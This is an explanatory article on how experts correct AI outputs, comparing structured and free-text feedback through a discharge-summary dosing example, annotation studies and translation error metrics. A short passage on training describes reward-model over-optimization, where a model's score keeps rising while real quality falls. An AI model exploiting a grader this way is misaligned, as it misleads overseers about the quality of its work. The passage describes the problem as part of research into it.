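# How Experts Correct AI Outputs: Structured Feedback, Free Text and Stated Confidence

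## What does an expert correction consist of, and what can an interface record?

An expert correction is a professional's recorded judgement that an AI output is right or wrong, with any repair or reason the professional adds. Examples include a doctor changing a dose in a note that a language model drafted, a translator highlighting a mistranslated clause, and a teacher overruling an automatic grade. The software stores only what the interface lets the expert enter, such as a click, a highlighted phrase, a new value, a typed sentence or a percentage, so most of what the expert knows at that moment is not recorded.

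Structured feedback uses fixed choices or fields, such as accept or reject, an error category or a replacement value. Free-text feedback is what the expert writes or dictates in her own words. The two differ in effort and quality, but either can repair the current output and help improve the model. For example, correcting a dose in a draft can ensure that the patient gets the right dose and help the model make fewer dosing errors in later drafts. A doctor who only retypes the number fixes the draft but may do very little for the model, because the new number doesn't show why she changed it.

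Hospitals already face this. Eleven doctors at Stanford spent ten weeks using an AI system that drafts summaries of hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found wrong drug names and diagnoses in consultation notes written by AI scribes. Twenty-seven of these programs are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

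### The cost of expert judgement

Models produce text far faster than professionals can read it. In training, experts can therefore judge only a small number of outputs, though they can still judge each one well (Ye and Benton, 2026, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*).

Budgets from medical test sets give a rough idea of what experts' time costs. For *ClinicalMC* (2026), medical students earned $5–20 an hour and clinicians $50–100. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test set, took about 80 physician-hours for 80 cases and cost about 860,000 yen in physicians' pay. The project's automatic grader made about 7,300 judgements an hour, though each was a far smaller task than preparing a case. Harder material takes longer. A physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write one case for the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), and independent review took another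 2 to 4. Correcting a draft is quicker than writing a test case, but it requires the same experts.

Around 30,000 people, including lawyers and doctors, train AI models for hourly pay through one San Francisco company, Mercor, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). When expert judgement is this expensive, a feedback form that discards most of it can be wasteful even if it saves the expert a minute.

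### One wrong dose, seven records

Suppose an AI system has drafted a discharge summary, the letter that tells a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. The patient is an 84-year-old woman who weighs 52 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart. One line of the draft reads "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". Apixaban slows clotting, which lowers the risk of a stroke.

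The drug's official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, sets the usual dose at 5 mg twice daily for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the form this patient has. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. She qualifies on age and weight, whatever her creatinine, so the line should read 2.5 mg.

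The reviewing doctor sees this at once. What survives of her judgement depends on the form in front of her.

| Form | What the software stores |
|---|---|
| Reject | "Rejected", for the summary as a whole |
| Error span | A highlight on "5 mg" |
| Category with severity | "Medication: wrong dose. Severity: major" |
| Replacement value | "5 mg" becomes "2.5 mg" |
| Written reason | "Aged 84 and weighs 52 kg, so she meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose" |
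| Instruction to the model | "For apixaban in atrial fibrillation, check age, weight and creatinine before you write the dose; if two criteria apply, write 2.5 mg" |
| Confidence | "97% sure that 5 mg is wrong for this patient" |

A bare rejection shows a later reader only that the doctor would not sign the summary. The problem might be the dose, the tone or a missing test result, and nobody can fix the summary without going through it again. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports similarly coarse verdicts from clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. Both reviewers trusted 249 of the 292 AI-written summaries, while 34 received partial trust and 9 were rejected. The reviewers also scored completeness, correctness and conciseness on five-point scales, which indicate the kind of fault but not where it occurs in the text.

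An error span is the stretch of an output that the expert marks as wrong. A highlight on only "5 mg" suggests that the drug and the frequency are acceptable, though a doctor in a hurry might highlight the whole line. The highlight doesn't show whether the dose is too high or too low. The right dose might be 10 mg, which is the label's dose for the first week of treating a clot in the leg or lung. Spans also work poorly for missing text, since there is nothing to highlight. This limitation matters in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of free-text comments on AI summaries, and complaints about missing or confusing information outnumbered complaints about invented facts.

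When an expert leaves text unmarked, a system may interpret the silence as agreement, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a framework built on a survey of 141 papers. That inference can be wrong. One of the AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* described a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. A system that treated her unedited text as approved would have recorded the false passage as correct.

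When experts label each error with a category and a severity, a hospital can count its dosing errors and review the dangerous ones first. But these labels don't include the correct answer, and the category "wrong dose" covers both a double dose and a half dose.

The replacement value corrects the dose for this patient but gives the model little to learn from. The label also calls for 2.5 mg to prevent clots after a hip or knee replacement, to continue prevention after at least six months of treatment for a clot, and when adults on 5 mg also take certain interacting drugs, such as ketoconazole or ritonavir. The change from 5 mg to 2.5 mg fits all of these cases and does not show when 5 mg would be right. A model could easily learn "old people get 2.5 mg" instead of the rule.

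Doctors also seem to stray from the rule in that direction. *Clinical Patterns and Appropriateness of Apixaban Dosing in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Gouda, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) examined US health records from 2015 to 2019 and found that 61% of the patients on the reduced dose did not meet the criteria for it. Those patients had a higher death rate than patients correctly on the full dose (an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77), with no clear difference in strokes. Frailer patients may have been more likely to get the low dose, so the higher death rate does not show that underdosing caused deaths. The 61% figure does show that many real prescriptions, if stored only as numbers, would be misleading examples of when to reduce the dose.

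A replacement does not prove that the original was an error, because some edits are matters of house style. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited physician-written and AI-generated summaries towards a common quality standard, and they changed the physicians' text more heavily.

With the written reason, a reader can work out when the dose should change and when it should not. For example, a patient of 84 who weighs 75 kg and has a normal creatinine should stay on 5 mg. A written reason can also record errors that don't fit in any value field. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed a higher dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening control of the disease. The reviewing clinician wrote that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the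 500 mg tablets, and that the repeat blood test had not yet happened. The error was in the explanation, so a corrected dose would not have recorded it. However, a person or program has to interpret a written reason. The doctor's note about apixaban mentions "the three criteria" without listing them, so it helps only a reader who already knows the label or can look it up.

An instruction to the model generalizes furthest beyond the case at hand, and it tends to go wrong in its scope. If the doctor leaves out "in atrial fibrillation", a system that follows the instruction literally will apply the age and weight criteria to a patient with a clot in the leg, for whom the label has no such rule. If the interface stores the instruction without the summary that prompted it, a later reader cannot check whether the doctor was right.

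A confidence level means little without the statement it applies to, and the choice of statement can change the level considerably. A doctor who has not seen the patient's full list of medicines can be 97% sure that 5 mg is wrong but much less sure that 2.5 mg is right, because the label advises against combining even 2.5 mg with the strongest interacting drugs.

### Error, severity and confidence

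Interfaces often combine three judgements in one control: whether the output is wrong, how severe the error is, and how confident the expert is. Severity is how much harm or loss of quality the error would cause. Confidence is the probability the expert gives to a stated judgement being correct, and it is worth collecting only if it roughly matches how often she is right.

An expert's confidence that an output is wrong often differs from how much harm the error could do. A misspelt ward name is certainly wrong and harms nobody. The apixaban line is certainly wrong and could do serious harm, since the drug can cause fatal bleeding. Suppose the chart instead listed two weights for the same woman, 58 kg and 63 kg, and a creatinine of 1.1. At 58 kg she should get 2.5 mg, and at 63 kg the draft is correct. The possible harm is as great as before, but the doctor now thinks the chance of an error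 is only about even. On a single "how bad is this?" slider from 0 to 10, she might well choose 5, which she would also choose for a definite mistake of middling importance. The score wouldn't show whether the draft needs fixing or somebody needs to weigh the patient first.

Recording an error's severity separately from the error itself can change how results are interpreted. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examines summaries of 100 emergency visits written by GPT-4, now an old model. Of these summaries, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The errors' potential for harm averaged 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. An error count alone would have made the drafts look more dangerous than they were, and the average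 score alone would have hidden the three most serious errors.

Experts may also judge whether an output is fit for use. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which 12 doctors assessed summaries from 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones an AI had drafted. They decided whether each was suitable for sign-off, and separately rated accuracy and potential for harm, among other qualities. They approved 92% of the AI drafts with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. Some AI summaries still contained incorrect information, so a record of only the sign-off decisions would overstate the summaries' accuracy.

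### From a click to a training signal

The seven records cover only part of the range of possible feedback. Metz and colleagues classify feedback partly by whether the person means to evaluate the output, instruct the system in what it should have done, or describe something that bears on the task. A rejection is an evaluation, a replacement is an instruction, and a written reason is mostly description. Feedback can also be absolute, about one output, or relative, comparing two. It can concern a single instance ("this dose is wrong"), a feature of many ("doses should take account of weight"), or the circumstances of the judgement itself ("I haven't seen the medication list"). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six forms: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions.

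Most training methods cannot directly use raw measurements from an interface, such as clicks and highlights. Metz and colleagues describe translating them as φ: m → (T, r), where m is the raw measurement, T is the target (the part of the output the feedback concerns), and r is a number for how good that target is. Clicking "reject" gives a T that covers the whole summary and a low r. Highlighting "5 mg" narrows T to those two words. If the expert supplies a better version, r can be 1, or lower if she is unsure of it, which is one way to use confidence as a weight.

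Information can therefore be lost after the interface has recorded it. Metz and colleagues mention that comments can be translated simply with a sentiment classifier, a program that turns a sentence into −1, 0 or +1. If the doctor's written reason were translated this way, the model would receive only a −1, without the age, the weight or the criteria.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note should contain, preserved the expert's judgement. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes the system under test. Clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes for a case, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A language model scored the notes against it, and the team accepted the rubric only if the clinician's favourite outscored the least favourite in all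 three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The failures may include early drafts, but the pass rate suggests that experts often know which note is better without being able to write down why, at the first attempt, in a form that a machine can apply.

### How a model learns from corrections

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, and training adjusts the numbers inside it to change which words are likely. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply an input, here the patient's chart, and the output they want, here the summary with 2.5 mg in it, and training makes that output more probable. This method requires corrected text, so it can't use a rejection alone, and its examples don't include the model's mistake.

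A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one of them marked as better. If a doctor corrects a draft that says 5 mg, the draft and the corrected version form such a pair. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes converting corrections in general into preference pairs. Experts can also choose between two outputs without correcting either. For *ProMedical* (2026), physicians with at least five years of practice earned $4 for each case they judged, and another senior physician settled disagreements over which answer was better.

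Training requires more comparisons between drafts than a hospital's doctors could make. Developers therefore use the doctors' choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs as a human judge would. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model learns from human judgements, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

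The reward model predicts the expert's judgments imperfectly, and prolonged training exploits its errors. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Ye and Benton saw this within a few hundred training steps when they trained a model against a weak grader. The score from their "expert", a stronger language model standing in for a person, rose for a while and then dropped. Their remedy was to stop at that point, collect fresh expert feedback on the new outputs and update the reward model, which requires repeated access to a scarce expert.

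If 2.5 mg of apixaban is preferred to 5 mg in every training pair, a reward model may score the lower dose highly for all patients. Adding a few pairs in which a doctor restored the 5 mg dose for a heavier patient with normal creatinine would penalise that shortcut.

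## How do quick structured feedback and free text compare in time and quality?

Clicking is quicker than writing, though how much quicker depends on the task, and people who write good feedback for ten minutes may not keep it up for thirty. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of correcting the same AI output. They measured how people performed with each, then trained two models on the feedback.

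### Four ways to correct a video description

In the experiment, 136 people watched short video clips and reviewed a one-sentence description of each. Each person used one of four methods. One group judged whether each description was right (yes or no). A second group clicked the wrong words (error selection), and a third clicked them and typed replacements (error correction). The free-text group could rewrite the description, add to it or confirm it. Everybody had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter contained one error, 15% contained two, and 10% were completely wrong.

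The participants were students working for extra credit, with a median age of 20, and the clips showed everyday actions that anyone can recognise. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about experts, whose feedback draws on knowledge that other people lack.

To score the feedback, the team split each description into components. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: a subject, an action, an object and a place. The quality score Q is the share of components that the participant handled correctly:

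Q = (δ(c₁) + δ(c₂) + … + δ(cₙ)) / n

n is the number of components, and δ(cᵢ) is 1 if the participant rightly kept, corrected or removed component i, and 0 otherwise. If the person in the clip actually puts down a blanket, a participant who changes "pile of clothes" to "blanket" scores 4/4, and one who misses the mistake scores 3/4.

Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by error selection. Error correction and free text took longest, with no significant difference between them over the whole session. Everyone sped up, mostly between the first 25 clips and the next 25.

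Free text had the highest average quality. Its lead was largest over yes/no (Cohen's d of 0.83, where 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect) and smallest over error correction (0.59). In the final quarter, however, free-text scores dropped below those for error selection and error correction. The free-text group had been slightly slower than the correction group until then, but became faster in that quarter.

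The scoring favours free text in two ways. First, yes/no answers are all or nothing, so a student who overlooks the blanket scores 0 with yes/no and 0.75 with any other method. Second, people who typed could earn credit for accurate details that the description had left out. One extra detail on a four-part description gives 5/4, or 1.25, although the published formula has no term for extras. The score therefore depends on the amount of information as well as its accuracy, which explains part of free text's early lead. Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put more weight on changes over time than on absolute scores.

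The free-text group's late drop is harder to attribute to the bonus for extra details. Extra details could only raise a score, so students who stopped adding them would have lost only the bonus. Error selection offered no bonus, so to score below that group, the free-text group must have handled fewer of the original components correctly. Their task was harder, though, because they had to supply the right word, while the selection group only had to click the wrong one.

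### Practice or fatigue?

Shahriari and colleagues suggest two reasons why free text became faster to write at the end. Practised writers may find it easier to compose a sentence than to locate and edit several separate words, or they may have been bored and written less carefully. Quality fell at the same time, which fits boredom better.

The time limit may also have contributed. To reach clip 76 within half an hour, a participant had to average less than 24 seconds a clip. Slow, careful writers may never have reached the last quarter, in which case the average there would come from the hastier ones.

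Speed alone is poor evidence of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, but the gaps were nearly identical whether all three agreed on a tweet or all disagreed. The annotators also gave the same label more often in a row over time, which may be a sign of inattention that timing alone would not reveal. A project could detect tired reviewers by mixing in outputs with known errors and checking whether the reviewers still find them.

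The late drop matters more in organised labelling sessions, where an expert works through a long queue, than for a doctor who corrects a few discharge summaries between patients. In long sessions, a short block of free text followed by structured correction may suit people better than either method throughout. Shahriari and colleagues suggest much the same, though they didn't test a mixed session.

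### Did better feedback make better models?

In the second half of the study, the team fine-tuned two vision-language models, which process video and text together. The models had to answer, yes or no, whether a description fitted its clip. The team used 80 clips for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

Free text takes time to write, so Shahriari and colleagues also tried generating it by having Llama 3, a language model, turn the structured feedback into a corrected sentence. The table gives the accuracy they report for each kind of feedback, as people entered it and after Llama 3 rewrote it.

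| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, as entered | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, as entered | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Among the original inputs, free text did best on both models and error correction came second. Yes/no feedback did well for the time it takes, and on Video-LLaVA it beat error selection. Shahriari and colleagues suspect that people disagree about exactly which words are wrong, which makes error selection noisier than yes/no feedback.

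Rewriting helped only when the feedback already contained the right answer. A program can turn "5 mg becomes 2.5 mg" into a sentence without inventing anything. If the feedback shows only that someone rejected the line, the program has to guess the correction. When Llama 3 did this, it wrote fluent sentences that were often wrong.

On Video-LLaVA, the rewritten corrections also beat the free text that people had written, by 82% to 75%, but on LLaVA-NeXT-Video the human free text stayed ahead, by 90% to 85%. The paper's conclusion mentions that rewriting helped corrections but not that they overtook human free text on Video-LLaVA. If the Video-LLaVA result held up, busy experts could fill in a field and have a machine write the text.

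A more basic problem with all these percentages is that the prompt for each clip included the user's feedback, between the description and the question, and the paper describes the same format for evaluation. In the yes/no condition, the prompt said that a user had been asked whether the information was correct and had answered "NO". The right output was also "No", so a model could get it right by repeating the user's answer without using the video.

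So the accuracy figures partly measure how well a model interprets feedback in its prompt. This may also explain why accuracy fell so much when yes/no answers were rewritten as sentences. Rewriting replaced an explicit verdict with a second, possibly false, description, and the model had to work out what the user had meant. Video-LLaVA's 26% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the rewritten sentences misled it. A test of lasting improvement would use new, unreviewed clips and no feedback in the prompt.

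The test also used only ten clips. Scoring one answer per clip would give only multiples of 10%, so figures such as 83.6% suggest that the team scored many people's feedback on the same ten clips or averaged several runs. Either way, a single awkward clip could account for the gap between 82% and 75%.

The comparison also uses the same number of clips for each method, but employers pay for reviewers' time. A reviewer could give many more yes/no answers in the hour she needs for a batch of written corrections. Shahriari and colleagues say that many reliable yes/no answers might be worth more than a smaller set of inconsistent explanations, but the experiment did not give each method the same amount of time.

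### Marking and correcting translations

The closest thing to a comparison with professionals comes from translation. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) had ten participants. Eight were students of translation or interpreting and two studied computational linguistics, though the paper calls them all "junior professional translators". All were native German speakers with advanced English. Each worked on 300 machine-translated sentences from TED talks, marking the wrong words in 100, correcting another 100, and choosing between the two methods for the rest.

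Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds longer on average. That works out to roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and a little over 50 to correct one.

The quick marks were much less consistent than the corrections. Participants' agreement on the share of each sentence that needed changing, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When participants saw the same sentences again, alpha for agreement with their own earlier responses averaged 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for marks.

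Corrections have their own bias, because people tend to make unnecessary edits when they are given a text box. The participants left 26% of the sentences untouched when marking and 0.3% when correcting, although the translations were of similar quality. For "It was a thick forest", the machine had written "Es war ein dicker Wald". One participant rightly changed "dicker" to "dichten", the word for a dense forest, but also replaced "Es war", which was fine, with a longer phrase. Training a model on that correction would treat both changes as necessary.

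When participants could choose between marking errors and correcting them, they marked 62% of the sentences. The policy they described most often was to mark wrong words and to correct sentences with words missing or in the wrong order. Yet 60% said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and so earned them more per hour. People who care about language may find it unsatisfying to point out a mistake without fixing it.

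Kreutzer and colleagues then successfully fine-tuned translation models on either kind of feedback. Their models receive only the English sentence when they translate, so this experiment avoids feedback leaking into the test. It suggests that marks can be worth the time for training despite the low agreement. But a translator who needs a usable German text today still has to correct the machine's output.

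### What does a reason cost?

Marks and corrections don't include the expert's reasons, and asking for them can add a lot of time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged AI answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took just under a minute on average to make each choice, then another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item to talk through their reasoning. Slow typing can't explain the extra time, because they gave their reasons aloud. They went back over the conversation, the answers and their decision, which takes time whether people speak or type.

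A much quicker option is to ask for evidence instead of an explanation. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers gave only a rating. Others also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. The researchers call this excerpt a rationale.

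Workers who had done at least 20 of the tasks took 29 seconds per page with a rationale and 27 without. The rationale had slowed them more at first. McDonnell and colleagues think a practised judge has to find the evidence anyway, so pasting it takes little extra effort.

That figure describes only the 8% of workers who reached 20 tasks, although they supplied about half of the judgements. Both versions of the task paid five cents, and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that some workers may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the version that looked like more work. Those who stayed may have been unusually quick at it.

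Kutlu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in which giving rationales doubled the time needed to annotate film reviews. The annotators were one of the researchers and two students. Their instructions were to highlight enough phrases to make a convincing case, usually several per review. Pasting one excerpt is less work. The time a rationale adds seems to depend heavily on how much annotators have to provide.

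Asking for the excerpt also raised the accuracy of individual workers' ratings from 65% to 80%, measured against trained assessors' judgements. The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating accuracy. Having to produce evidence may make people read more carefully, and it makes random clicking harder to get away with. Self-selection could account for some of the gain.

Rationales improved accuracy less when the team pooled several opinions. With five workers per page, accuracy was 86% without rationales and 92% with them. The result for a single worker is more relevant to hospitals, where one doctor usually checks a summary. But a doctor presumably starts well above 65% accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement.

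Excerpts can also help the next reviewer. In another version of the task, a second worker saw the first one's rating and excerpt and could change the rating. Together, the two workers reached 85%, and the review took experienced workers about 26 seconds.

In the apixaban case, an excerpt would mean highlighting "84 years" and "52 kg" in the patient's chart. That takes seconds, and software can check that the words are there. The excerpt shows which facts the doctor relied on but not the rule that connects them to the dose. Free text could supply that rule. Kutlu and colleagues decided against free text for crowd workers because it attracts a lot of irrelevant text that is hard to check. This should be less of a problem with a small group of known professionals.

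Some reasons apply to a whole batch of outputs, and an expert could give those once. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some annotators described their own relevant experience before they began labelling material for harm. The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with this step and 43.8 without it, and each item took about the same time or slightly less with it. The researchers project that the time saved on labelling would make up for the time spent on the first step after about 48 items, but they call the projection illustrative. It relies on a per-item saving that was not statistically significant, and it ignores fatigue.

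The initial questions, which asked annotators to describe their experience, also led them to disagree with each other more and to choose labels at the extremes more often. More disagreement would be a bad sign when judging a dose with one right answer, but it could be informative for a question such as whether a letter would frighten a patient.

### Helping people read before they click

Much of the effort in any review goes into reading, whatever form the feedback takes. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) kept the feedback as a simple choice between two AI answers but changed how people read them. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims with one piece of information each. For example, "He has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and one about directing. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws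 links between similar claims in the two answers. The full text stays available.

The team recruited 160 people online, who each made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. They picked the better answer 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, but took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims. When the researchers left out people who said they were completely certain, the gain in accuracy rose to 6.4 percentage points.

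"Better" here means the answer that human raters had preferred in an existing Anthropic dataset, so accuracy measures agreement with those raters. Random guessing would score 50%. The improvement is about one more matching choice in every 21, which is modest for 18 seconds per choice, but it could still be worthwhile if the choices are used to train a model.

Before testing people, Shi and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model scored the answers and a formula added varying amounts of randomness to the choice. Splitting helped most when the simulated annotators were erratic. When they were nearly consistent, splitting alone stopped improving the results, partly because the simulation gave every claim equal weight, whereas real readers can skip trivial claims.

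A further test with 36 people compared the full interface with versions that each lacked one feature. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links between matching claims, and 63% without the fading that shows people what to read first. The differences are small, but the fading may help more than the links.

It is unclear whether a list of separate claims would help a specialist, because Shi and colleagues deliberately removed questions that called for professional knowledge. An expert may already know where to look, in which case the list would only slow her down. But it could be a good place to record corrections. A doctor could reject the claim about the dose and accept the rest, which would show exactly which part she thought was wrong without asking her to highlight anything.

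One participant warned that a person who reads only the claims may miss the overall impression of the text. Splitting a text into claims can also hide errors in how the claims relate. A summary might correctly state that a patient takes two drugs but dangerously omit that they interact, and a reviewer checking each claim separately would pass them all.

### Does giving feedback change the reviewer's trust?

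Reviewers learn about a system while they correct it, and the form of the feedback might affect what they conclude. If fixing errors by hand made a tool seem worse than it is, people might stop using a good one. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report three experiments on this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer, but the detailed results are weaker than this suggests.

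In the first experiment, 107 Mechanical Turk workers checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Half only said whether each result was right. The others also had to fix the errors by deleting and drawing boxes. The researchers had prepared every result in advance, and the system was right 80% of the time in all three rounds, whatever the participants did.

People who fixed the boxes did not report significantly lower trust. The difference in their estimates of the system's accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the results section reports it as not significant. The only significant difference was that they perceived a greater decline in the system over time than the others did. The new analysis is not a fully independent confirmation of the team's 2020 study, which found lower trust, because two of the four groups it analyzes are the original participants.

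The other two experiments used text. A program sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and displayed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback for the system to use, some corrected its decisions, and some both corrected its decisions and changed the list of words. Feedback showed no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 online workers or the 94 computer science students.

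Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from subjectivity. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most. Correcting the box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes, while changing the words feels more like teaching it how you think. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the text system explaining its decisions when the face detector did not. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

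If they are right, experts might react differently to different parts of the same draft. A wrong dose is an objective error, and correcting such errors repeatedly could make a doctor think less of the tool, while rewording a paragraph to suit her own style might not. Unlike the participants, though, she could choose to give no feedback, and she might see the tool improve when she did give it.

In all groups in the text experiments, people thought the classifier had become more accurate by the last round, although its accuracy had not changed. The experiments did not measure whether they also checked it less carefully. If reviewers do become less careful as they get used to a tool, they are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They would then make fewer corrections, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

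## What do fixed error categories capture, and what do they miss?

A fall in corrections is easier to interpret if someone also counts the model's errors by type and severity. An error taxonomy, a fixed list of defined error types that all reviewers share, makes this possible. Professional translation has the most developed taxonomy.

### How translators turn errors into a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two EU research projects. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). A translator reads the whole document, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (conventions such as how to write names and currencies). Each has subcategories, such as omission under accuracy. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or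 grammar, and a minor one is a smaller imperfection. The "neutral" label is for matters of personal taste and carries no penalty.

Each major error adds 5 penalty points, each minor error adds 1, and each minor punctuation error adds 0.1. Translators mark at most five errors in a passage, so the worst possible score is 25. A passage too garbled to mark up also gets 25.

Suppose a German leaflet reads "Nehmen Sie zweimal täglich eine Tablette ein. Bei Schwindel rufen Sie bitte Ihren Arzt an." (Take one tablet twice a day. If you feel dizzy, please call your doctor.) A machine translates it as "Take a tablet every two days. With dizziness please call your doctor.."

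| Error span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "every two days" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "With dizziness" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| ".." | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The passage scores 6.1. A patient who followed it would take a quarter of the prescribed dose, yet five awkward phrases would carry the same penalty as that one mistake. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 because, of the values they tried, it best balanced keeping rankings stable and telling translation systems apart, not because it reflected how much harm an error could do. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level above major, but the team dropped it because what counts as critical depends on the context.

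Other weights give very different scores for the same errors. *LQM* (2026) restores the critical level and adjusts for length:

Score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total points / number of words))

A minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, with no discount for punctuation. The leaflet has 7 penalty points in 12 words, so it scores 42 out of 100. If the translator marks the dose error as critical, the score drops to 0. In a 120-word leaflet, the same three errors with the dose marked as major would give a score of 94, although the patient would still take the wrong dose. The annual machine translation competition WMT (2026) scores the errors that automatic checkers find by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, which gives the leaflet 85. Anyone who wants to recalculate a score when priorities change needs the marked errors, because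 they can't be recovered from the score.

Freitag and colleagues hired six professional translators for each of two language pairs to sort machine translation errors into fixed categories. Mistranslation made up 33% of the errors from English to German and 42% from Chinese to English. Punctuation made up 20% of the errors into German but under 2% of the machines' penalty points, so an unweighted count would have overstated its importance. Developers could also use the categories to see what each system needed to improve. One English-to-German system was outstanding in accuracy and average in fluency, while another had the opposite profile.

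The translators chose "other" for at most 0.5% of errors, which suggests that the list covered nearly everything they wanted to record. But they didn't all use the categories in the same way. One translator into German used "awkward style" more than the rest, and another barely used it.

This evaluation's improvement over earlier ones seems to have come more from asking professional translators than from using error categories. The competition's own ratings, many of them from crowd workers, had placed some human translations below most of the machines. MQM ranked every human translation above the machines, but so did other professional translators who only gave each passage a score from 0 to 6.

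### Marking errors without categories

Categorising errors takes time and requires trained people. In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a less demanding method. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as major or minor, but don't categorise it, except for a special tag for omissions. They then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks in view.

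Ten professionals experienced in MQM, paid twice the usual hourly rate, used it to annotate 13 German translations of the same English texts. Two other groups, one of bilingual annotators and one of translators, used ESA on the same material. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods ranked 95% of the pairs of translation systems in the same order as an earlier, official MQM campaign.

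The evidence on consistency is less clear. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA scored higher on every measure of agreement, but their figures include an exception. When the same people repeated the task two months later, the linear correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, but the rank correlation was 0.15 for ESA and 0.21 for MQM.

Different annotators also agreed more with each other under ESA, but the comparison was uneven. The team compared its two ESA groups with each other, but compared its MQM group with the official campaign's annotators, who had used different software, worked through the translations in a different order and marked more than six times as many errors per passage. Both MQM groups annotated the same translations, so the choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of method.

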